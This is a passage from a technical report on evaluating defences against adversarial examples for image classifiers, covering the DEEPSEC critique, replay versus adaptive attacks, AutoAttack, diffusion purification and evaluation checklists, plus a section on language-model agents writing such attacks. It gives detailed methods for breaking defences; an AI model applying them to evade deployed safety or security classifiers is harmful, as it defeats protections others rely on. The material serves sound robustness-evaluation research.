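The FGSM and JSMA comparisons are the most convincing because they use DEEPSEC's own network. The 100% figures for BIM and PGD come from other work, so differences between the networks could explain part of those gaps. Still, it would be surprising if an undefended MNIST network withstood PGD on almost a fifth of images at such a large budget.

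Ling and colleagues published no error bars. Sixteen runs of DEEPSEC's FGSM code averaged 32.7%, with a standard deviation of 6.8 points. The reported 30.4% is well within one standard deviation of that average, but 66% is almost five above it, so chance can't explain the gap. If two attacks both vary this much, the difference between single runs has a standard deviation of $6.8\sqrt{2}$, or 9.6 points, so a difference of less than about 19 points could easily be noise. Textbook FGSM has no random step, so such a wide spread is itself a reason to look for a bug.

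DEEPSEC's version of PGD training also differs from the original in that it trains on clean images as well as adversarial ones, uses a smaller network, and stops after 20 passes over the training data instead of 83. Mixing in clean images isn't wrong in general, and ART's trainer does it by default, but it produces a different defence under the same name. Carlini thinks these changes may be why DEEPSEC ranked a weaker form of adversarial training above PGD training. Replaying old attacks could also have produced that ranking without any bug, and DEEPSEC's results aren't enough to distinguish the two causes.

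Carlini examined DEEPSEC's implementations of four attacks and one defence, and found a serious flaw in each. The 12 attacks and 12 defences he didn't examine may be fine, but finding flaws in all five is a bad sign. All five methods already had correct public implementations that DEEPSEC could have used as a check.

Such mistakes still happen. Carlini (2024), in *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, examined Sabre, a defence accepted at the same conference as DEEPSEC, five years later. A bug in Sabre's evaluation code had caused gradient masking, and correcting one line reduced its robust accuracy to 0%. Sabre's designers responded by adding a component, but it contained a second bug. Changing one more line brought robust accuracy below the baseline.

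### The reply from DEEPSEC's authors

The dispute began on DEEPSEC's GitHub page in February 2019, before the critique appeared, with *Attacks are not run on defenses in an all-pairs manner* (Carlini, 2019), which argued that a defence can only be judged by attacks that run against it. DEEPSEC replied that users could run the attacks on most of the defended models by swapping the model file.

This is a fair answer about the software. Many defended models have the same architecture as the raw model, so the attack code can load their weights instead, although this simple swap may fail for a defence that changes the input or needs special handling. The draft critique had claimed that the code couldn't attack a new defended model at all, and the published version leaves that claim out. But the reply doesn't resolve the problem with the published tables, because their results come from runs in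 which nobody swapped the weights file.

Carlini also presented the critique as a poster at the conference that published DEEPSEC. According to Ecosyste.ms' catalogue entry for the repository, *DEEPSEC*, the code was last changed on 21 May 2019, within days of the critique, and 15 issues were still open years later. According to the project page, the code has been restructured for readability, but users who follow the page's instructions still make the adversarial examples from the raw models.

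Carlini recommends ignoring DEEPSEC's main security tables except as evidence about transfer, and says that most of the defences in them had 0% robust accuracy against the best attacks of the time. The DeepFool control supports this reading. Even then, the tables should be interpreted cautiously, because the faulty attacks determined which examples DEEPSEC kept.

### ManiGen's results as a replay experiment

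Liu and colleagues also replayed examples made against an undefended classifier, on a smaller scale. These are the published accuracies:

| Dataset | Defence | Clean images | Carlini-Wagner examples | ManiGen examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | MagNet | 98.1% | 100% | 97.5% |
| MNIST | Adversarial training | 98.4% | 99.5% | 64.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | MagNet | 81.5% | 54.7% | 46.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial training | 86.2% | 88.5% | 73% |
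| STL10 | MagNet | 48.9% | 51.5% | 37% |
| STL10 | Adversarial training | 81.7% | 62% | 58.5% |

In four of the six rows, the defended system did better on Carlini-Wagner examples than on clean images. If a network has to label every image, its accuracy under a direct attack should not exceed its clean accuracy on the same images, because the attacker can always submit the originals unchanged. The Carlini-Wagner examples were therefore no more effective than unchanged images against the adversarially trained networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10.

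Sampling noise could account for the increases of 1.1 and 2.3 points, since 2.3 points is only about nine of the 384 images. Even allowing for noise, the attacks failed. The Carlini-Wagner attack, one of the strongest available when it has the right target, was used here against the wrong target.

The two MagNet rows are harder to interpret because rejections count as successes on adversarial images but not on clean ones. If MagNet rejected some clean STL10 images, counting those rejections as successes too could turn the apparent gain under attack into a loss.

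The number of images is also uncertain. Liu and colleagues say they used 384 per dataset, but five of the accuracies on attacked images can't come from 384 images. For example, 374 correct answers would give 97.4% and 375 would give 97.7%, so 97.5% is impossible. The same is true of 64.5%, 51.5%, 58.5% and the 1.5% that the undefended STL10 classifier scored on ManiGen examples. All five would fit a sample of 200. Two other values, 54.7% and 46.9%, fit 384 but not 200, so perhaps some experiments used fewer images. The margin of error for an accuracy near 50% is about 7 points with 200 images, compared with 5 points with 384.

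#### Does ManiGen beat Carlini-Wagner?

Accuracy was lower under ManiGen than under Carlini-Wagner in all six rows, and Liu and colleagues conclude that ManiGen is the greater threat to defended classifiers. Some differences are too large to be noise, such as the 35 points for adversarial training on MNIST, but others could be chance, such as the 3.5 points for adversarial training on STL10.

The larger differences show that ManiGen's pictures transferred better to these defended systems. There are two obvious explanations, and they have very different implications:

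- ManiGen relies on an autoencoder for its direction, so its pictures may be less closely tied to one classifier's boundary.
- ManiGen may simply have changed the pictures more.

Liu and colleagues report no perturbation sizes, so their sample pictures are the only direct evidence of how large the changes are. ManiGen's MNIST digits are visibly noisier than the Carlini-Wagner ones, the two attacks' CIFAR-10 pictures differ less, and most of their STL10 pictures look similar. ManiGen's advantage against the adversarially trained networks shrinks in the same order, from 35 points on MNIST to 15.5 on CIFAR-10 and 3.5 on STL10, as one would expect if larger changes were responsible.

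For MagNet the order is reversed, with differences of 2.5, 7.8 and 14.5 points. Larger changes could still be part of the explanation, because MagNet's detectors catch strong noise well on simple digits but may do worse on photographs. Settling this would require the measured distances or a comparison at equal distance.

The result also depends on the Carlini-Wagner setting $\kappa$, which controls how far the attack continues past the decision boundary, but Liu and colleagues give no value for it. At $\kappa = 0$ the attack produces images that only just cross the boundary, like DeepFool's, and these are the most likely to stop working when a new network is trained. Without a retrained undefended network as a control, the experiment can't show how much of the 88.5% on CIFAR-10 comes from the adversarial training and how much from the new weights.

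Success rates for separate attacks put only loose limits on the per-image worst case. On CIFAR-10 with MagNet, the Carlini-Wagner examples succeeded on 45.3% of images and ManiGen's on 53.1%. An attacker with both sets could reduce accuracy to 1.6% if they succeeded on almost entirely different images, but only to 46.9% if ManiGen's succeeded on every image where the Carlini-Wagner examples did. This range covers only replayed images. Liu and colleagues chose not to run an adaptive attack on MagNet, so a real attacker could potentially push accuracy below 1.6%.

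### When replay is the right test

Replaying saved adversarial examples against a new defence takes only one prediction per picture, so a student can do it on an ordinary laptop. The test is also easy to reproduce, because two laboratories that download the same files give every defence the same pixels, and neither has to install, tune or debug an attack. If they report different accuracies for the same defence, the cause must be in the defended system or the scoring.

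Replay is also a fair test if the threat model assumes an attacker who doesn't know about the defence. Suppose a photo site classifies uploads with a public network but secretly compresses them first. An attacker downloads the network, uses it to make adversarial pictures and uploads each one once. Replay reproduces this attack exactly, with the public network as the base classifier and the same network with compression as the defended one.

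The assumptions are narrow, however. If the site shows the attacker what label each upload received, the attacker can keep trying new pictures instead of relying on a fixed set. Even an attacker with a single try might expect some unknown processing and choose pictures well past the decision boundary, for example by raising $\kappa$ or attacking several networks at once. Replaying minimal changes would then underestimate an attacker who knows nothing specific about the defence. A good replay set should include examples made to transfer, all within a stated budget.

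A bad result is more informative than a good one. If a defended classifier mislabels a replayed picture that is within the budget, the failure is real, whichever model the attack originally targeted. A tester can therefore use replay as a first screen and drop a defence that does badly before spending days on direct attacks. A defence that does well still needs to be tested with direct attacks.

A public set of examples also becomes less useful over time, because designers can train on it or tune their defences until the score improves. The organisers of a comparison could make a second set from a newly trained network and keep it private. Other laboratories could then not check the scores until the organisers released the files.

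## Attacking the defended classifier

MagNet handled Carlini-Wagner examples well in Meng's tests, but those examples came from attacks on the undefended classifier. Later in 2017, Carlini and Wagner attacked MagNet itself, assuming an attacker who knows how MagNet works but doesn't have its particular autoencoders. They trained their own autoencoders and searched for images that got past several of them at once. These images also got past the real MagNet, with changes only slightly larger than those needed to fool an undefended network.

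In 2018, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences from that year's ICLR machine-learning conference whose developers claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical guarantee. Seven relied on what they called obfuscated gradients, a form of gradient masking caused by non-differentiable steps, randomness or very long computations. Attacks built with BPDA, EOT and reparameterisation defeated six of the seven completely and the seventh partly. Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training was one of the two defences that didn't rely on obfuscated gradients.

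Designers then began to test their own defences with adaptive attacks. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that the share who did so rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. But Tramèr and colleagues found a stronger attack on each of thirteen recent defences from leading conferences. They used only existing techniques, so the weakness was in how designers had combined them.

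### How to build an adaptive attack

The first step is to find out what the defence relies on, from its code as well as its paper. One of the thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues examined runs three networks for every class, draws ten random vectors each time, adds four terms into a score, and then applies a detector. They compared the four terms and found that only one differed much between classes. Ordinary PGD on that term alone reduced accuracy to below 5% on both MNIST and CIFAR-10, and few of the altered images triggered the detector.

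The second step is to choose a loss. It has to account for every component that could stop the attack, and a higher loss should always mean a more successful attack. The loss used in the original evaluation of asymmetrical adversarial training did not meet the second requirement. This defence has a classifier and ten detectors, one per class. If the classifier labels an image "dog", the dog detector has to accept it. Once the attack had fooled the classifier, it raised the highest score among all the detectors for wrong classes, so it could use its perturbation budget on the ship detector while the classifier was labelling the image "dog".

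Tramèr and colleagues instead picked one wrong class $t$ at a time and maximised

$$L(x',t) = \begin{cases} Z(x')_t - \max_{i\neq t} Z(x')_i & \text{while this lead is below } \kappa \\ h_t(x') & \text{afterwards,} \end{cases}$$

where $h_t$ is the score from the detector for class $t$. The first line makes the classifier answer $t$ by a small margin $\kappa$, and the second makes the matching detector accept that answer. They ran the attack for each of the nine wrong classes and kept the best result. With the detectors set to reject 5% of clean images, robust accuracy fell from 30% to 11%.

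An attack can cover every component of a defence without a separate loss term for each. "Turning a Weakness into a Strength" proposes another detector, which makes two checks. It rejects an image if random noise changes the prediction too much, which happens close to the boundary between classes. It also rejects an image that takes too many attack steps to push over a boundary. Its designers attacked it with a sum of four loss terms, which is hard to optimise because one term can dominate the others. Tramèr and colleagues instead made a high-confidence adversarial example with PGD, then searched along the straight line between it and the original for a point that passed both checks. This reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0%, and the detector caught none of the images.

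The third step is to restore usable gradients. BPDA and EOT are often enough, but not for k-winners-take-all, a defence that sets all but the largest outputs of each layer to zero. Tiny changes to the image alter which outputs are kept, so the loss jumps up and down irregularly, and the gradient at any point describes the loss only very close to that point. Tramèr and colleagues instead estimated the average slope over a wider neighbourhood. They used 20,000 random perturbations for each of 100 attack steps, or about two million evaluations per image, which is a thousand times AttackBench's limit.

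An attacker can sometimes remove the operations that make a defended network hard to attack. A defence based on error-correcting codes passed its outputs through a sigmoid function and several logarithms, which made the gradients numerically unstable. Tramèr and colleagues removed these operations from the attack's version of the network and used a loss based on logits.

The last step is to test the finished images on the unmodified system, because images that fool a simplified copy may not fool the real defence. This happened in the earlier rounding example, with the attack that stopped at a pixel value of 0.46. Tramèr and colleagues used 100 random vectors to get stable gradients when they attacked the defence with three networks per class, but they tested the resulting images with the original ten.

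### A detector that adds noise

A 2019 paper called "The Odds are Odd" proposed a detector that shows why the loss matters so much. Its designers assumed that random noise disturbs the classifier's answer more for an adversarial example than for a clean image. Let $y$ be the predicted class, $i$ another class and $\delta$ random noise. The detector computes

$$\bar\Delta_i(x) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_\delta\big[Z(x+\delta)_i - Z(x+\delta)_y\big]}_{s_1} + \underbrace{Z(x)_y - Z(x)_i}_{s_2}$$

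and rejects the image if the result exceeds a threshold for any $i$. The term $s_2$ is the predicted class's lead without noise, and $s_1$ is minus its average lead with noise. The sum is therefore the amount of lead that noise removes.

These invented numbers, for one other class and a threshold of 3, show how different attacks fare:

| Image | Lead without noise | Average lead with noise | Lead lost | Rejected? |
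|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean image | 6 | 5 | 1 | No |
| PGD | 30 | 12 | 18 | Yes |
| PGD with EOT | 30 | 25 | 5 | Yes |
| Carlini-Wagner | 0.1 | −4 | 4.1 | Yes |
| Matched to a clean image | 6 | 5 | 1 | No |

PGD keeps raising the loss, so the wrong label's lead in its examples is abnormally large. Carlini-Wagner stops just across the decision boundary, where noise easily restores the original label. The detector's designers had also tried PGD with EOT, which makes the wrong label more resistant to noise but still produces an abnormal lead.

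Tramèr and colleagues looked for images whose logits resemble those of an ordinary picture from another class. They took a clean image $x_t$ of class $t$ and used PGD to minimise

$$\|Z(x') - Z(x_t)\|_2^2 .$$

On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, where the designers had reported a detection rate of 71.4%, this attack always fooled the classifier, and the detector caught only 17% of the images. A version of the detector that used ten kinds of noise and needed more computation caught 10%. It probably did worse because each of its tests had to be more lenient to keep the same false positive rate.

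They then applied EOT to the new loss, so that the logits also matched when noise was present. The detector flagged none of the resulting adversarial images, though it did flag some clean ones. EOT had failed for the designers because they had combined it with the wrong loss.

The logit-matching attack might not work if the detector were attached to an adversarially trained network, because the logits of such networks are hard to match within a small budget. Tramèr and colleagues leave that question open.

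### Results on the thirteen defences

Eight of the thirteen defences have results in the form of accuracy on CIFAR-10 under $L_\infty$. The "before" column gives the accuracy under the designers' attack, or under Tramèr and colleagues' rerun of an attack of that kind:

| Defence | Budget | Before | New attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-winners-take-all | 8/255 | 13.1% | 0% |
| The same, with adversarial training | 8/255 | 50.0% | 0.16% |
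| New training loss (Max-Mahalanobis) | 0.031 | 24% | Under 0.5% |
| Error-correcting codes | 0.031 | 57% | Under 5% |
| Ensemble trained for diversity | 0.01 | 48.4% | 0% |
| EMPIR, an ensemble of low-precision networks | 0.1 before, 0.031 after | 13.5% | 1.5% |
| Mixup inference, which blends the input with other images | 8/255 | About 57% | 43.9% |
| ME-Net, which drops pixels and rebuilds the image | 8/255 | 35% | 15% |
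| The same, with adversarial training | 8/255 | 50% | 32% |
| Asymmetrical training, classifier with detectors | 8/255 | 30% | 11% |
| Asymmetrical training, detectors alone | 8/255 | 55% | 37% |

The two detectors that use noise detected no adversarial examples, as described above. Attacks on the defence with three networks per class succeeded on every CIFAR-10 image and also evaded its detector. On MNIST, each adversarial example fooled this defence about 90% of the time, because its answers are random. A defence that compresses MNIST digits was supposed to keep 75% accuracy when an attacker could change 55 pixels, but the median attack changed only 14.8, about as many as for an undefended network. The thirteenth defence, which protects speech recognition, raised the median change an attacker needed from 41 to 46, on a scale with 65,536 levels.

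Some of these defences kept accuracy well above zero. Mixup inference kept 43.9%, but the adversarially trained network inside it scored 42.5% without the defence, so almost all the robustness came from the training. In three cases, a defence combined with adversarial training was less robust than adversarial training alone. ME-Net, for example, reached 32% accuracy, while the same kind of network reaches more than 40% with ordinary adversarial training. This is probably because the attack used during training was too weak against the defence, so the network was never trained on the worst examples. Mądry and colleagues' FGSM-trained network failed in a similar way.

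### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Few testers will put this much work into every defence they compare. Croce and Hein therefore proposed AutoAttack in 2020, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning for each defence:

- APGD, the version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, with the cross-entropy loss.
- APGD again, aimed at one wrong class at a time, with a loss called the difference of logits ratio (DLR).
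- FAB, which looks for the smallest successful change, also aimed at one wrong class at a time.
- The Square Attack, which uses no gradients.

An image counts as robust only if it survives all four attacks, so the result reflects the worst case for each image. The attacks differ enough that one often succeeds where another fails. The Square Attack can reveal that a network is vulnerable even when its gradients are useless to an attacker.

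The DLR loss deals with a common form of accidental gradient masking. In its simpler, untargeted form it is

$$\mathrm{DLR}(x,y) = -\frac{Z(x)_y - \max_{i\neq y} Z(x)_i}{Z(x)_{(1)} - Z(x)_{(3)}},$$

where $Z_{(1)}$ and $Z_{(3)}$ are the largest and third-largest logits. For a cat picture with logits 2, 1 and 0, the value is −0.5. If a network multiplies all its logits by 100, every label stays the same, but the probability of "cat" becomes so close to 1 that the gradient of the cross-entropy practically disappears. The DLR loss is still −0.5, because the factor of 100 cancels out.

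RobustBench, a public leaderboard, uses AutoAttack to rank defended classifiers. To keep the ranking reliable, it excludes models whose gradient with respect to the image is zero, models that make random choices, and models that run an optimisation for each image (Croce, Gowal and colleagues, 2022, *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*). These rules remove most of the cases in which the standard attacks would fail for technical reasons. They also exclude most of the input transformations described earlier in this report, and Croce and colleagues acknowledge that the rules may hold back useful defences.

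AutoAttack can miss weaknesses in other defences too. Its designers had tested four of the thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues studied, and two of those four held up partly against AutoAttack but were completely broken by a custom attack. AutoAttack also can't be run directly on a detector, because it doesn't account for rejected images.

### Defences that optimise at test time

Croce and colleagues examined nine defences of the kind that RobustBench excludes for optimising at test time. Some of them alter each image before classifying it, and others adjust the network itself. These are the robust accuracies on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 under $L_\infty$, with the robust accuracy of the same network without the defence in the last column:

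| What the defence does for each image | Running time | Reported | Re-measured | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solves a differential equation inside the network | 2× | 57.8% | 52.2% | 53.9% |
| Raises the loss for all classes at once | 46× | 65.7% | 61.0% | 63.0% |
| Raises confidence in the predicted class | 8× | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% |
| Makes the image look clean to a discriminator | 40× | 52.7% | 43.8% | 49.3% |
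| Restores similarity between altered copies | 407× | 63.8% | 58.4% | 59.4% |
| Takes one learned purification step | 4× | 65.1% | 12.6% | 7.7% |
| Makes predictions agree across altered copies | 518× | 51.0% | 3.7% | 0.0% |
| Removes noise with a generative model | 176× | 69.7% | 33.7% | 0.0% |
| Corrects the network's inner layers (at 2/255) | 59× | 34.5% | 5.6% | 0.0% |

Four of the five defences that started from a fairly robust network made it less robust, and the fifth made no difference. The other four defences helped, but their accuracy stayed well below the 49.3% to 66.6% that the networks in the first five rows reach without any such defence. The 34.5% in the last row comes from Croce and colleagues' reproduction of the designers' test, for which the designers had reported 50%.

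The defence that changes the image to raise the network's confidence in its predicted label is almost a pure case of gradient masking. It hardly ever changes the label, so it can't correct a mistake. But it makes confidence high almost everywhere, which flattens the loss and hinders both PGD and the Square Attack. RayS, which uses only labels, isn't affected. With 10,000 queries, it reached 66.6% both with and without the defence.

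Croce and colleagues had to adapt BPDA to attack the defence that makes predictions agree across altered copies. Replacing the whole optimisation with the identity function uses only the gradient at the final image, so they averaged the gradients at the final image and all the intermediate ones. This pushed the whole sequence towards a wrong label.

Several designers had relied on replayed examples, which are especially misleading when they come from AutoAttack because, by default, it returns the original picture when it fails. The network in the first row of the table resists AutoAttack on 53.9% of images, so more than half of the supposed adversarial examples passed to the defended version were unaltered photographs. The defended version classified 60.9% of all the replayed images correctly, which looked like an improvement of seven points. When Croce and colleagues replayed images from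 APGD, which keeps its best attempt even if that attempt fails, accuracy was 52.2%.

### Diffusion-based purification

Most recent work on test-time defences concerns diffusion models, which are generative networks trained to remove noise from an image in many small steps. DiffPure adds random noise to the submitted image to drown out the attacker's changes, removes the noise with a diffusion model, and gives the result to an ordinary classifier. Its designers reported a robust accuracy of 70.64% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

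*DiffAttack* (2023) gives three reasons why AutoAttack fails against such defences: the gradient can vanish or explode over so many steps, computing it takes too much memory, and the results vary randomly. DiffPure's designers had avoided the memory problem by attacking with an approximate gradient. *ADBM* (2024) notes that later researchers found this attack flawed, and that some of their replacements used too few attack steps or random draws.

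An exact gradient is possible with a technique called checkpointing, which Du, Hill and Cai (2026), in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, apply as follows:

1. Run the purification forwards and save only the image and the noise at each step.
2. Starting from the last step, reload one saved image and recompute that step.
3. Compute the slopes for the step, multiply them into the gradient, and discard everything else.
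4. Repeat until the gradient reaches the original pixels.

Memory use on the graphics card then stays about the same regardless of the number of steps, but every step has to run twice. The saved images still take up ordinary memory, though they are small compared with the network's internal values.

With exact gradients, Du and colleagues measured a robust accuracy of 45.69% for DiffPure. *DiffBreak* (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, 2024) reports 48.05%, and *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) cites a third re-evaluation at 45.83%. The three results agree within the margin of error of *DiffBreak*'s 256-image sample, which is about 6 points. The approximate gradient used in the original evaluation therefore probably explains most of its 25-point overestimate.

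#### How many tries the attacker gets

As with other random defences, DiffPure's score depends on how many times the test purifies each image and how it combines the results. If DiffPure labels an altered image correctly 90% of the time, a test with a single purification will probably count that image as robust. If the test requires ten correct labels in a row, the chance of passing falls to $0.9^{10}$, or 35%, but a majority vote over ten purifications is almost always right.

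Kassis and colleagues measured DiffPure in both of these ways. Robust accuracy was 17.19% when one mistake in ten purifications counted as a successful attack, and 39.45% with a majority vote. These figures describe different threat models, so neither is the one correct result. A service that lets people resubmit an image without limit should expect roughly the first figure or worse, while a defender who can run ten purifications per image can get the second. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* says that researchers still disagree about how to treat this randomness, so any comparison needs to state the rule it used.

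Another attack in *DiffBreak* defeated even a majority vote. It changes neighbouring pixels together in smooth patterns that random noise doesn't easily mask, and it left DiffPure with about 3% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 0% on ImageNet. These results can't be compared with the others because the attack limits an estimate of the visible difference instead of the $L_\infty$ distance.

#### Errors in exact gradients

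Code meant to compute exact gradients can still get them wrong. Kassis and colleagues found that a rounding difference in a standard library could make the backward pass evaluate the diffusion model at slightly different times from the forward pass. A more serious error can occur in attacks on defences that use their own gradient to guide purification. The attacker then needs the gradient of a gradient, which common software doesn't keep unless the user asks for it. Without it, the attack runs with no error message but treats the defence's guidance as a constant, so it is no longer a true white-box attack. *TARO* (2026) also describes this error.

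An attack that omits part of the gradient can make a defence look much more robust than it is, as happened with MimicDiffusion. This defence builds its output from pure noise and uses the submitted image only as guidance, so the missing part of the gradient is the only part that depends on the image. Its designers reported 92.67% robust accuracy. With the gradient corrected, Kassis and colleagues measured 25.78% under a majority vote, and 2.73% when one misclassification among 128 purifications counted as a successful attack.

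These attacks also take a lot of computing. *Keep It Real* (2025) reports an attack on a diffusion-based defence that started from 64 correctly classified images and took two days on two A100 graphics cards. Only nine of the images (14.1%) were still classified correctly afterwards. That is about 1.5 card-hours per image, so attacking the full CIFAR-10 test set would take around 15,000 card-hours.

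### Fixed suites or custom attacks?

A fixed suite is useful because everyone runs the same test. If two networks on RobustBench differ by five points, the difference can't come from one having faced a more skilful attacker. Scores from custom attacks can depend on the attacker's skill. Mixup inference, for example, scored about 57% under its designers' adaptive attack and 43.9% under the one by Tramèr and colleagues, and neither number could be fairly compared with the score of a defence that a third group had attacked.

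Tramèr and colleagues argue that no fixed suite of attacks can be enough, because someone can always build a defence that stops a given attack without being robust. They conclude that people have to design adaptive attacks by hand. There is strong evidence that attacks are more effective when the attacker knows the defence. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tested JPEG compression as a defence on pictures of shopping pages that an AI agent has to read. Accuracy was 40.0% against an attacker who didn't know about the compression and 8.3% against one who did.

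RobustBench's entry rules are a reasonable compromise for adversarially trained networks, which are deterministic and have usable gradients. Other defences need a custom attack. Croce and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches. Testers first replay strong adversarial examples from the undefended network, then run black-box attacks, then APGD on the whole defence, with BPDA or EOT where needed, and finally write an attack for that particular defence.

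#### Can a language model write the attack?

It is now less certain that adaptive attacks need a human designer. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents could produce adversarial examples against a given defence. These agents are programs in which a large language model reads files, writes code and runs it. In results published in July 2025, the strongest combination of agents broke 87% of tidy re-implementations written for teaching, but only 37% of defences in their original research code.

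In their March 2025 preprint, Carlini, Rando and colleagues describe how they built the benchmark. They searched more than 600,000 papers and selected 211 varied defences with public code. They could get only 46 of these to run, mostly because of outdated libraries and missing instructions. Some papers had several implementations, which gave 51 in total. The 24 teaching versions came from a Google self-study course.

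The gap between 87% and 37% suggests that messy code caused much of the difficulty, although the two sets also contain different defences. Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 75% of the teaching versions and 13% of the research code. Claude Opus 4 was only slightly better on the teaching versions, at 79%, but broke 30% of the research code, where the best agent in the preprint had broken 21%.

These models are several generations old, and AI agents have become much better at long programming tasks, so 37% is probably far too low for late 2026. A successful attack on the benchmark doesn't settle whether a defence works, since some of the implementations are simplified or poorly tuned. But the adversarial examples are easy to check, whether a person or an agent made them. Failure to find any is much weaker evidence about the defence, whether the attacker is an agent or a human.

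Agents could also make custom attacks more comparable. A test-bed could run the same agent against each defence with the same time and computing power. The results would still depend on the agent's skill.

### What can stay modular

A test-bed can accommodate custom attacks while using the same images, perturbation budget and scoring rule for every defence. The defended classifier can also be a standard module, as long as it is a single function that includes all pre-processing, detectors and randomness, and returns a label or a rejection.

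The attack's loss and gradients can't be standardised in this way. The loss depends on what the defence checks, as with the detector that adds noise, and the gradients depend on how the defence computes its answer. VCR-Bench's adaptive mode only runs an existing attack against the defended classifier, so the user still has to work out both.

The pseudocode from the four-module test-bed therefore needs an attack chosen for each defence:

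```
defended = load_defence(name)        # image in, label or "reject" out
attack   = load_attack_for(name)     # its own loss and gradients

for x, y in test:
    x_adv = attack(x, y, budget, defended)
    if not within_budget(x_adv, x, budget):
        x_adv = x                    # an invalid image counts as no attack
    record(defended(x_adv), y)
```

The attack may inspect `defended`, replace a rounding step, remove a layer or use more random draws than the real system does. None of this can distort the score, because the test-bed checks the budget itself and the unmodified defence labels the final image. AutoAdvExBench similarly leaves the method to the agent and measures only the images it returns.

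Some defences need less custom work than others. Kassis and colleagues compared the standard attack from AutoAttack with DiffAttack's special loss, using correct gradients for both. Against DiffPure with a majority vote, both gave a robust accuracy of 39.45%. For this defence, a standard loss was good enough and only the gradient code had to be custom. A test-bed could have designers supply that code with their defence, as ART does with `estimate_gradient`, but the tester would have to check it.

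## Checking that the attack was strong enough

Suppose a defended classifier still labels 60% of the images correctly under attack. Either those images have no adversarial example within the budget, or they do and the attack missed them. The tester can't tell which from the 60% alone. The accuracy of one defence that Tramèr and colleagues broke fell from 50.0% to 0.16% under a better attack. A new defence may stop even an attack that did well in AttackBench, for reasons that don't arise on AttackBench's networks, so the tester needs evidence about how well the attack works on the particular defence being tested.

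### Inexpensive checks

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) includes a checklist of common mistakes in evaluations. Several of its checks are based on the idea that an attacker who can do everything another can, and more, should succeed at least as often. If the stronger attacker succeeds less often, something is wrong with its attack.

An attack's success rate shouldn't fall as its perturbation budget grows, though it did in DEEPSEC's MNIST results. With no limit on the budget, the attacker can replace the whole image, so accuracy must reach zero. Even with a limited budget, some results are impossible. On MNIST, the median $L_2$ distance from a digit to the nearest digit with a different label is less than 9, so no defence can correctly claim that the median distance needed to fool it is above 9.

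If doubling the number of steps still produces new adversarial examples, the attack stopped too early. Carlini and colleagues say that white-box attacks at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet usually converge within 100 to 1,000 steps, although some cases have needed a million. Few real attackers could compute 100 steps but not 1,000, so the threat model rarely justifies a low number. This check doesn't detect attacks that fail because the gradient is zero, as with the rounding defence described earlier. The image stays the same after 100 steps or 200, so the attack appears to have converged.

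An iterative attack such as PGD should beat a single-step attack such as FGSM, because PGD can also produce the image that FGSM produces. If FGSM does better, the tester can plot PGD's loss at each step for one image. The loss should mostly rise, and if it doesn't, a smaller step size may help.

Gradient attacks should also beat gradient-free ones, since an attacker who has gradients can ignore the gradients and run the Square Attack. If the Square Attack finds adversarial examples that PGD missed, the defence is probably masking its gradients. The tester should compare the attacks image by image, because averages can hide such cases. Random noise provides an even cruder comparison, for which the checklist suggests trying at least 10,000 random changes per image.

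These invented results for one defence show how the checks work together:

| Attack | Budget | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, 100 steps | 8/255 | 62% |
| PGD, 200 steps | 8/255 | 62% |
| PGD, 100 steps | Unlimited | 35% |
| FGSM | 8/255 | 58% |
| Square Attack | 8/255 | 41% |

The attack seems to have converged, but it fails the other three checks. Robust accuracy is at most 41% and could be far lower.

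Gradient-free attacks do badly against defences that make random choices, so they are a weak check on those defences. Carlini and colleagues suggest fixing the random choice at one value first. If the attack still fails, randomness isn't the cause, and the attack probably has a bug.

They also warn that the items on their list are "neither necessary nor sufficient". A useless defence could pass them all, and the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues, one of the strongest defences at the time, didn't satisfy every item.

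Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, found a defence of the kind this warning describes. In 2018, Athalye and colleagues had listed five signs of obfuscated gradients, which largely match the checks above. Other researchers had begun to treat the absence of all five as proof that a defence was sound. Parametric noise injection, which adds random noise inside an adversarially trained network, showed none of the five in its designers' tests. On 100 ImageNet classes at 4/255, one version raised accuracy under PGD from 50.9% to 60.6%. When Popovic and colleagues averaged the gradient over 25 random draws, as in EOT, accuracy fell to 44.5%, lower than without the noise. The same happened with all 16 versions they tested.

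Researchers still cite the 2019 checklist, and some respond to it by running AutoAttack. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) does this on 1,024 images, citing AutoAttack's variety of attacks and automatic convergence checks. Running AutoAttack covers several items on the checklist, but not the requirement to adapt the attack to the defence.

### Planting an adversarial example

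The checks so far look for signs of failure in the results. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, instead give the attack a problem that they know has a solution. They modify the defended classifier so that an adversarial example certainly exists, then see whether the original attack finds one. For most classifiers the test works like this:

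1. Take a test image $x_c$ and draw 999 random images around it, all a little inside the budget. Draw one more at a corner of the permitted region, where every value has moved up or down by exactly $\varepsilon$.
2. Run all of these images through the defended network up to its last layer, and save the features $f^*(x)$ that the last layer would receive.
3. Train a new last layer $g$ with two classes, one for the original and the 999 inner images and one for the corner image. If $g$ makes any mistake on them, skip this test image.
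4. Shift the boundary between the two classes until it almost touches the corner image, so that few other images count as adversarial.
5. Run the original attack, with its original settings, on the new classifier $h = g \circ f^*$, starting from $x_c$. It succeeds if it finds any image within the budget that $h$ puts in the corner class.

The corner image is within the budget and has a different label from $x_c$, so it is an adversarial example by construction. Everything before the last layer stays the same, including any step that hides the gradients. If the attack can't find an adversarial example here, its failure on the real defence is weak evidence of robustness.

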